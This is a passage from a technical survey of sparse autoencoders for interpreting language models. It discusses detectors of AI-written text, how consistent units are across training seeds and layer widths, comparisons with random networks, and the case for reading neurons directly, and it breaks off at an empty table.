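A classifier needs labels, so it can only detect attributes that someone has already thought of, whereas an autoencoder doesn't need labels. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using units to find out which attributes a model represents, and supervised methods to study an attribute that researchers have already chosen. Absorption is less of a problem when units are used to find attributes. A unit that misses a fifth of the relevant texts is a poor detector, but it can still help researchers notice an attribute, which they can then label and test.

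In 2025, Movva and colleagues used such units to generate hypotheses about collections of text. One unit for expressions of surprise or shock predicted higher engagement with news, and another for concerns about food safety predicted lower restaurant ratings. The researchers used the language model only as a tool for studying the texts.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the argument that autoencoders are useful for discovery. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one unit separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to a flaw in the dataset, in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. However, when they ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation, so they could have found the flaw without an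 autoencoder.

Another unit fired on ungrammatical sentences, and its activity often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also indicated the problem, but the single unit was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues still see two advantages for units. Public databases already describe many of them, and several units can reveal separate patterns, whereas a classifier provides only one overall direction.

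### Detectors of AI-written text

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to detectors that may affect students, job applicants and authors. A person accused of submitting AI-written work can't easily challenge a score from an opaque network. Dugan and colleagues follow Peng and colleagues in arguing that the main benefit of a classifier built on units is that people can interpret it, not that it is more accurate.

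The method records each unit's highest activation anywhere in a document, at four layers of Gemma 2 2B. A language model writes and tests a description of each unit, and the method keeps only units whose predicted and actual activation levels on 50 documents have a rank correlation of at least 0.7. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then uses the recorded activations of these units to classify the document. The explanation consists of the units that contributed most to the classification, with their descriptions.

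Dugan and colleagues trained the detectors on about 610,000 documents from the COLING collection, which includes text from 41 language models. They compared three versions with a fine-tuned network and with a classifier based on over 930 stylistic features, such as punctuation and parts of speech. The table gives AUC as a percentage, with only the well-described units in use:

| Detector | Similar documents | New documents, COLING | New documents, RAID |
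|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic features | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Units of the original autoencoders | 95.2 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| Units after further training on the COLING texts | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Units trained on the fine-tuned network's activity | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |

The fine-tuned network was best on documents like those in its training data, but the autoencoders with further training did better on new documents. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, these autoencoders caught 89% of the AI texts in the new COLING documents, compared with 53% for the network. Restricting them to well-described units lowered their AUC on those documents only from 95.9 to 95.3, while the same restriction lowered the original autoencoders' AUC by six points.

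These results don't overturn the earlier comparisons with classifiers. The main results omit logistic regression on the activity of the unmodified language model, the method that usually beat units in the study of 113 datasets. The fine-tuned network and the units trained on its activity both did worse on new COLING documents, so the better results may come from leaving the language model unmodified rather than from the units. Units were also unnecessary for a readable detector in a narrower test on academic peer reviews, with GPT-4o as the AI author. Stylistic features alone reached an F1 score of 99.6%, against 99.8% for the well-described units of the original autoencoders.

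The explanations are only as good as the descriptions. The earlier description that mentioned legal prose but left out recipes would easily pass this test, with a rank correlation of 0.87, so a detector could give a reader an incomplete reason for its verdict. The reader can still test the stated reason by editing the text, and can object if the verdict depends on something like a final full stop.

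## Training again with a new seed, more data or a wider layer

If the units of a sparse autoencoder match the attributes of its data one to one, a second training run on the same data should find the same units. Each run starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. A new seed changes neither the data nor their attributes, so any difference between the two finished layers comes from the training. Comparing the two runs requires no labels or list of true attributes, so researchers can apply this test to real language models.

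### Matching the units of two runs

Two runs may learn the same units in a different order, so comparing unit 7 of one layer with unit 7 of the other would be pointless. Researchers instead compare dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. The simplest rule pairs each unit with its nearest neighbour in the other layer, but several units may then have the same partner. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose that units A and B from one run have these similarities to units X and Y from another:

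| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

A and B are both nearest to X. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.20. The algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65.

Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the dictionary vectors. They counted a unit as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Later work, such as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), still uses this threshold. Two units are very unlikely to reach it by chance. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random vectors typically has a similarity of about 0.15. But a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of 46 degrees, at which only about half of a vector's squared length lies along its partner's direction.

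Units matched across training runs can behave differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether removing a unit had the same effect as removing its match from another run. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the researchers shuffled the matches, so the matching finds related units. However, even among 512 strong matches in one layer of the image model DINOv2, 208 failed.

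### Agreement between seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 units on activity from Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they shared 42% of their units. Layers of about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, shared 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's units still had no match in any of the other eight.

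The units that fired most often tended to recur in every run, and the rarest tended not to recur at all. Many unmatched units still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

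Agreement rose with longer training and fell with wider layers and more active units. It was higher for ReLU and gated autoencoders, which use an L1 penalty, than for TopK. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined these differences more closely. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 units each on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit, they calculated the share of other runs that contained a dictionary vector with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares several designs on the same layer:

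| Design | Active units | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible units but the worst reconstruction for a given number of active units. Poorer reconstruction does not explain all of the difference in stability, because the L1 autoencoder with 91 active units explained about the same variance as the TopK autoencoder with 32, yet its units were clearly more stable. TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results here, although in one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial datasets TopK recovered nearly all the attributes and BatchTopK almost none. This supports their suspicion that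 TopK's success was specific to the artificial data.

Width had a less consistent effect than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of units from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable units fell from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M.

### What the unstable units have in common

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable units fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable units. The unstable units responded mostly to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable units more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". Unstable units also contributed less to the reconstruction. Because they fired less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable units, but this still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions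 much less.

The individual units did not recur, but their dictionary vectors occupied much the same part of the activity space in every run. The main directions of one run's unstable units accounted for another run's unstable units about as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often divide a common region in different ways. However, this region covers about 60% of the 768 dimensions by their measure of effective dimension, so the finding locates the unstable units only roughly.

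The researchers also showed how real attributes could produce unstable units. They made artificial data from 100 attributes in 32 dimensions, with eight present at a time. Eighty attributes had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but units for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that crowding in a small subspace is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish this as the cause of every unstable unit in GPT-2.

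*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives a related explanation for why runs differ on attributes that form curves. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, activity for different temperatures or ages lies along a smooth curve. One run might place units at 10 and 30 degrees, and another at 20 and 40. Both could reconstruct the curve well, so the difference wouldn't mean that either was wrong.

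### More training data

Poor agreement could simply mean that the autoencoders needed more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million activity vectors and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared unit. On Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

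| Training vectors | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

At 5 million vectors, BatchTopK's reconstruction was already close to that of the reference autoencoder, but the two had hardly any units in common. A researcher who stopped training once the reconstruction was good enough could therefore get quite different units than a longer run would produce.

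The study probably does not measure the effect of the seed. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list consist of units with the same index number in both layers. With thousands of units per layer, this would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same random weights. The study also compares a small run with a large one, rather than two large runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end. More data thus makes runs more alike, but they still depend on the starting weights.

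### Wider layers and splitting

A wider layer can change the units even if the seed has no effect. Suppose a narrow layer has only one unit for numbers, and half the numbers in the data are dates and half are percentages. Let n be the direction for all numbers, d the direction added for dates and p the direction added for percentages, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The activity is then n + d for a date and n + p for a percentage. The unit's best dictionary vector is (2n + d + p)/√6. The unit fires on both kinds of number and leaves a squared error of 0.5 for each.

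With two units, the layer can use (n + d)/√2 for dates and (n + p)/√2 for percentages. The error is zero and only one unit is active at a time, but no unit fires on numbers in general. Replacing a general unit with more specific ones in this way is known as splitting. With a third unit, the layer could represent n, d and p separately, but two units would have to be active for every number. In absorption, the general unit remains but stops firing in some cases. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of a unit for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages.

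The usual matching rule can also miss splitting. The original unit has a similarity of 0.87 to each of its two replacements, so a nearest-neighbour comparison would count it as having survived in the wider layer.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a case that Bricken and colleagues observed. A unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three units, one responding to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ordinary text.

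### New units and simpler parts

A wider layer appears to represent attributes that a narrower one misses, as well as splitting existing attributes into finer ones. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 units. They inserted units from a wider layer into a narrower one and measured the reconstruction error. Adding a unit usually lowered the error if its similarity to every existing unit was below 0.7, which suggests that it carried new information. Adding a more similar unit usually raised the error because the layer then represented the same thing twice, so these units worked only as replacements for their counterparts in the narrower layer.

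Narrow layers miss some attributes altogether. Of the 1,536 units in the second-narrowest layer, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-unit layer. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar units in the narrower layer had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower layer's squared error was 3.29 on inputs that activated the "make sure" unit, compared with 2.70 on other inputs.

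Wide layers have the opposite problem, because some of their units seem to combine simpler attributes. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 units, on the dictionary vectors of a layer with 49,152 units. It used about four units to reconstruct each vector. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The vector for Android, the operating system, broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

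Together, these parts explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. The remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The second autoencoder's width was also arbitrary, and a different width would probably have given different parts. Its units resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of similar width, which suggests that wide layers partly recombine what narrower ones already represent. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as it does with units for coloured shapes.

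None of the widths Leask and colleagues tried gave a list that was both complete and made up of indivisible attributes. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

### General units that return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about wide layers. They assume that every input is a sum of a few attributes from a very large but fixed set. Under further conditions, they prove that a layer too small to represent them all still recovers the most frequent attributes if it has the right number of active units and a nearly optimal loss. Wider layers should then keep the units for these attributes and add units for rarer ones.

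They tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one list of numbers. Their autoencoders had 512 to 131,072 units. In the layers of 4,096 units, about 70% of the dictionary vectors had a match in every wider layer. A split unit can pass this test, so their comparison of activations is a useful second check. It required a correlation of 0.7, and 60% to 66% of units passed. A replacement that fires on exactly half of a rare unit's inputs can still pass, because its correlation with that unit can be about 0.71.

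The best evidence that splitting is not permanent comes from words that begin with A. In a layer of 512 units, one unit fired on 96% of examples beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". At 2,048 units, separate units fired on most of these words instead, and the general unit fired on only 24% and 34%. At 131,072 units, a general unit again fired on 95% and 93%, alongside separate units for the two-letter beginnings.

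The number of active units also rose with the width of the layer, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower layers as many active units as the widest, the general unit was no longer temporarily lost. The splitting in this case therefore seems to have resulted from too few active units rather than from the width. The example with dates and percentages works the same way, since a layer that can use only one unit per number cannot also use a general unit.

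These results weaken the claim that wider layers must keep getting more specific, but they don't show at what width the list of attributes is complete. The theory could also explain why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds in wider layers, since the attributes that a wider layer adds are rarer. So far, only results from embedding models support the theory's predictions, whereas Leask and colleagues studied an ordinary language model.

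### Images and text

The same concept can also have more than one direction within a single model. *Same Concept, Different Directions* studied four models that place images and captions in a shared space, including CLIP. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on the images and the text, then looked for the units that best identified each of 65 labelled kinds of object. The image unit and the text unit for the same object had an average cosine distance of 0.511, equivalent to an angle of about 61 degrees. Separate training alone doesn't explain the difference, because matched units from two image autoencoders, or from two text autoencoders, were closer together.

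The model represents a jet in a photograph and the word "jet" in a caption in two different directions. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct both may therefore use two units for one concept. If the layer is too narrow for that, it may merge the two directions and reconstruct both less accurately. Whether the photographed jet and the word count as one attribute or two depends on the definition, though a person would probably say one.

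### Artefacts or a sample of real attributes

Paulo and Belrose regard the units as a useful way of dividing a model's activity, not as a list of what the model uses. On that view, many units are artefacts of the starting weights. Peng and colleagues' theory suggests instead that each run finds only part of a much larger set of real attributes.

The simplest version of the sampling explanation doesn't fit the data. If each of Paulo and Belrose's runs had drawn 32,768 attributes at random from a fixed stock, an overlap of 42% would imply a stock of about 78,000. Roughly 99% of a run's units would then recur in at least one of the other eight runs, but only about 65% did. For sampling to explain this, the stock would have to contain a core of attributes that nearly every run finds and a very large number that any one run is unlikely to find. The tendency of frequent units to recur is consistent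 with such a stock. But a run that draws from an enormous stock of rare attributes would leave about as many unmatched units as a run that produces artefacts, so counting matches can't show whether the unmatched units are rare attributes or artefacts.

Good descriptions of unmatched units are weak evidence that those units represent real attributes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that units could also have well-scoring descriptions when the autoencoder's inputs came from a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable units fell sharply on that network, so stable units seem to depend on something GPT-2 learned, not on the autoencoder alone.

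The status of unstable units is less clear. Removing them does little harm, which suggests that many are unimportant to the language model, but they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new layer from the units that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activity about as well as an ordinary layer, but training moved some of its units towards less reproducible directions, presumably because those directions reduced the error. Many unstable units may be inexact versions of real but minor attributes, which each run divides up differently.

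Even perfect agreement would not prove that the units were true attributes, and Nelson and colleagues treat it only as a precondition. For example, principal component analysis normally returns the same directions, apart from their signs, every time it is run on a given dataset, whether or not any of them is an attribute. Training on different data is a harder test. When Peng and colleagues did this, pairs of autoencoders shared 26% to 59% of their dictionary vectors, while the median for principal components was 1%. But a unit for a combination of attributes could also pass this test if the combination were common in both datasets.

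## Comparisons with random units and with ordinary neurons

If half the texts in a test activate a unit, guessing is right half the time, so a description that is right 90% of the time beats guessing. This alone does not show that the autoencoder is responsible, because the high score could also come from regularities in the text or from what the language model learned. To credit the autoencoder, a researcher needs a comparison that should fail, such as the same test on a system that never had the training in question. Le and colleagues made such a comparison when they repeated their search for a face unit in a network with random weights.

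Researchers studying autoencoders trained on language models have tried randomising the language model, freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values, and testing the language model's own neurons without an autoencoder.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

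| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | All weights, as they stood before training |
| Redrawn | All weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Partly redrawn | All weights except those that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token appears in the trained model |

The autoencoders used TopK with 32 active units and an expansion factor of 64. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen units. It was then given passages with marked tokens and judged from a unit's description whether those tokens had activated the unit.

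On the largest model, scores for the random versions overlapped with scores for the trained version, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions, and often far lower for the control. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one. This agrees with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, in which description scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

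A random network can produce units with good descriptions because it treats the same word the same way each time. Suppose the token "Paris" has the random vector p, and the first layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result, Wp, reflects no learning, but it is the same whenever "Paris" appears. An autoencoder can learn a unit for that direction, and the description "the word Paris" will fit the unit perfectly. The control removes this regularity by giving "Paris" a new vector at every appearance.

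The same reasoning covers inputs that contain several attributes. If an input is a sum of attribute directions g₁, g₂ and so on, with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, then

Wx = z₁(Wg₁) + z₂(Wg₂) + …

The matrix changes the attributes' directions but not their strengths, so those that are rare in the input are just as rare in the output. Real networks also apply cutoffs, which complicates this. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could make unstructured noise easier to reconstruct with few active units. They leave open whether random language models mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add some of their own.

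### Attributes of the text and workings of the network

A unit in an autoencoder trained on a random network can respond to the word "Paris" even though the network has learned nothing. A good description score therefore supports the claim that a unit responds to the word, but it is not evidence that a language model has learned about Paris and uses what it learned. For this reason, the random-network result weakens claims about what a trained model computes more than claims about the data.

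Movva and colleagues used units to find patterns in news headlines and restaurant reviews, so it made no difference to them whether the language model relied on those patterns, but someone who wants to explain why a model gave a certain answer does need to know. An autoencoder trained directly on photographs doesn't raise this question, because there is no second network whose workings the units could misrepresent.

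Training still changed the units in ways that the description scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where pₜ is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its strongest examples. A unit that fires only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract attributes. In the random versions it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth, so their units remained tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, since the control had high entropy throughout, but units that fire on many different tokens and still have accurate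 descriptions are hard to explain without training.

Other measures also separate trained from random networks. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable units when they trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2 than on a trained one. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing models that extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is a special case, because a meaningful attribute such as the word "serendipitous" is already rare in the text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare.

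Interventions can't produce the same false positive, because a language model with random weights predicts text very badly however its activity is changed, so it has no sensible behaviour for a unit to change. But an intervention in a trained model may succeed even if the autoencoder has learned little, and testing for that requires a different comparison.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised the autoencoder instead. Besides their tests on artificial data, they compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

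- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors stay at random values and training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a nearly frozen decoder, each dictionary vector can turn, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the nearly frozen version came from watching a JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its dictionary vectors had hardly changed direction.

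The experiments covered two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with an expansion factor of 32 and 500 million tokens of training text. In the main results, the restricted versions scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for full training. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting labels from the best single unit, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. In the editing test, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French.

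These figures come from different restricted versions, and none of the versions matched full training on everything. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active units, trained on the twelfth layer of Gemma:

| Version | Explained variance | Best single unit | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
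| Frozen decoder, vectors in all directions equally | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, vectors spread like the real activity | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The version that scored 0.69 on single units scored only 0.55 on editing. Across all layers and designs, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single units and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions are equally good.

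Half of the editing score depends on leaving other attributes alone, so a layer that changed nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen version explained none of the variance and predicted labels no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for full training. In the later of the two Gemma layers, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The frozen versions match full training in these cases mainly because even the fully trained units barely worked for editing. In the table above, the full layer scores 0.22 above 0.5, and the two frozen decoders exceed 0.5 by only about a quarter as much.

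### How random a nearly frozen decoder is

The autoencoder with the nearly frozen decoder did as well at editing as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given direction lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 random starting vectors is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. They conclude that this version cannot have found the true directions and must succeed by combining almost random ones.

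However, the limit leaves more room for learning than this suggests. If r is a unit's random starting direction and t is a perpendicular direction that carries an attribute, the dictionary vector

v = 0.8r + 0.6t

has length one and satisfies the limit. It has a similarity of 0.6 with t, whereas the best of 73,728 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. Each nearly frozen vector can thus contain a large learned component, even though most of it is random.

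Stricter limits help to show how much this component contributes. If each vector must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, the learned component can be at most 0.31. Under this limit, the autoencoder scored 0.681 on editing and explained 0.691 of the variance, compared with 0.562 and 0.430 for a decoder frozen at the same kind of random vectors. Allowing the vectors to turn slightly recovered about three quarters of the editing score lost by freezing them, and about 60% of the lost explained variance. Training makes an important difference here, but the editing test doesn't show whether it has produced accurate dictionary vectors or mostly random ones with a useful component.

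### Whether the units or the tests are at fault

A description test concerns what makes a unit fire, which depends on the encoder. When only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, so good descriptions are to be expected. The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison. In that version, only about 30% of the BatchTopK units scored above 0.7, while fully trained units averaged 0.90. The test therefore distinguishes trained units from units with random firing, although some random units pass.

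The single-unit test is easier for a random encoder because researchers choose the best unit from a very wide layer. Suppose legal texts shift the language model's activity in a particular direction. In 2,304 dimensions, a typical random encoder vector has an overlap of about 0.02 with that direction, but the best of 73,728 has about 0.09. The test reports the score of this best unit. The score holds up on new texts because the unit does carry some information about legal prose, even though it did not learn that information through training.

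Korznikov and colleagues criticise the tests rather than sparse autoencoders in general, which fits their results. A wide random layer does well enough on some of the tests that a high score is poor evidence of recovery, but this does not show how many of a fully trained autoencoder's units match attributes. The researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the difference on each test.

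They also inspected units for the image model CLIP, comparing trained autoencoders with entirely random ones. Some trained units in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, so inspection did not always distinguish trained units from random ones.

### The wide layers inside a language model

Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed too polysemantic to study. If neurons are easier to interpret than they appeared, a separate sparse layer may be unnecessary. Each layer of a language model contains a small network, called an MLP, that reads the activity vector, computes a longer list of neuron activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and adds the following to the activity vector:

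h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

Each neuron has a fixed vector wᵢ, just as each autoencoder unit has a dictionary vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activity vector has 4,096 numbers and each MLP has 14,336 neurons, so the MLP hidden layers are already overcomplete, with an expansion factor of 3.5. Unlike an autoencoder, an MLP is not trained to be sparse or to reconstruct its input.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested these neurons on a simple grammatical task, in which the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that accounts for the choice. To test one, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb:

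faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing kept) / (whole model − nothing kept)

For example, suppose the preference is 5 points in the whole model, 1 point with every neuron at its average, and 4.6 points with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A second measure is taken with the circuit removed and everything else kept, and the preference should then disappear.

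On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both measures, and circuits made of autoencoder units were no sparser. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers used the output of the MLP, which is the sum of all the neurons' vectors, instead of the neurons. Neurons have a special status because the model applies its cutoff-like function to each one separately, whereas one could rotate the axes of the output without changing what the MLP can compute. Using the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the autoencoder units.

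Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the model trained for conversation names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer, and picked out 23 whose descriptions formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for capitals. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. In a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

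These neurons clearly affect the answer, but a sparse circuit doesn't imply that each neuron in it stands for one attribute. The same 200 neurons might also take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The case for clean neurons

Neurons in many recent models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each sign as one pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

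The estimate depends on what counts as one attribute. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata doesn't regard this neuron as an arbitrary mixture, because its responses developed in a way that makes sense. But someone who saw only the inputs might well count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two attributes. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise.

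Cammarata also disputes the evidence for superposition. When researchers first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the neurons had originally been hard to interpret because a lack of space caused superposition, these improvements should not have made them interpretable.

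Yet autoencoders have revealed attributes in InceptionV1 that were not apparent from individual neurons. Its early layers contain neurons that detect curves at various angles, with gaps at some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders have units that detect additional curves, and that some polysemantic neurons split into more specialised units. These results come from early layers, whereas Cammarata's argument about architecture concerns the last layer, so both could be right.

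In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%.

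Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. Random text makes this an easy test, as it does for autoencoder units, but two other tests were harder. In one, activations simulated from a neuron's description repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, at least where it fired strongly. In the other, the agents could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

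### What a neuron adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have the same effect on the model's output each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In each case it makes the word "John" more likely, but the automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

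In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure concerns what the neuron's fixed vector wᵢ adds to the model's activity at a given moment, not how many neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron passes this test, but Bricken and colleagues' rater, who also considered what activated a neuron, might have given it a low score.

The same distinction applies to autoencoder units. A unit's dictionary vector can promote a single concept while its encoder fires on several. A frozen encoder with a trained decoder is an extreme case. A fair comparison would therefore test both neurons and units on their inputs and their contributions.

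A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder units also tend to do worse than such classifiers. Neurons steered about as well as trained methods, whereas AxBench had found that units steered worse than a simple difference in means. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't establish that neurons steer better than units.

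### How many neurons a model needs

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study published online at the end of November, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, as in Tigges and colleagues' result, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons for every token. The results for the dense families were:

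| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
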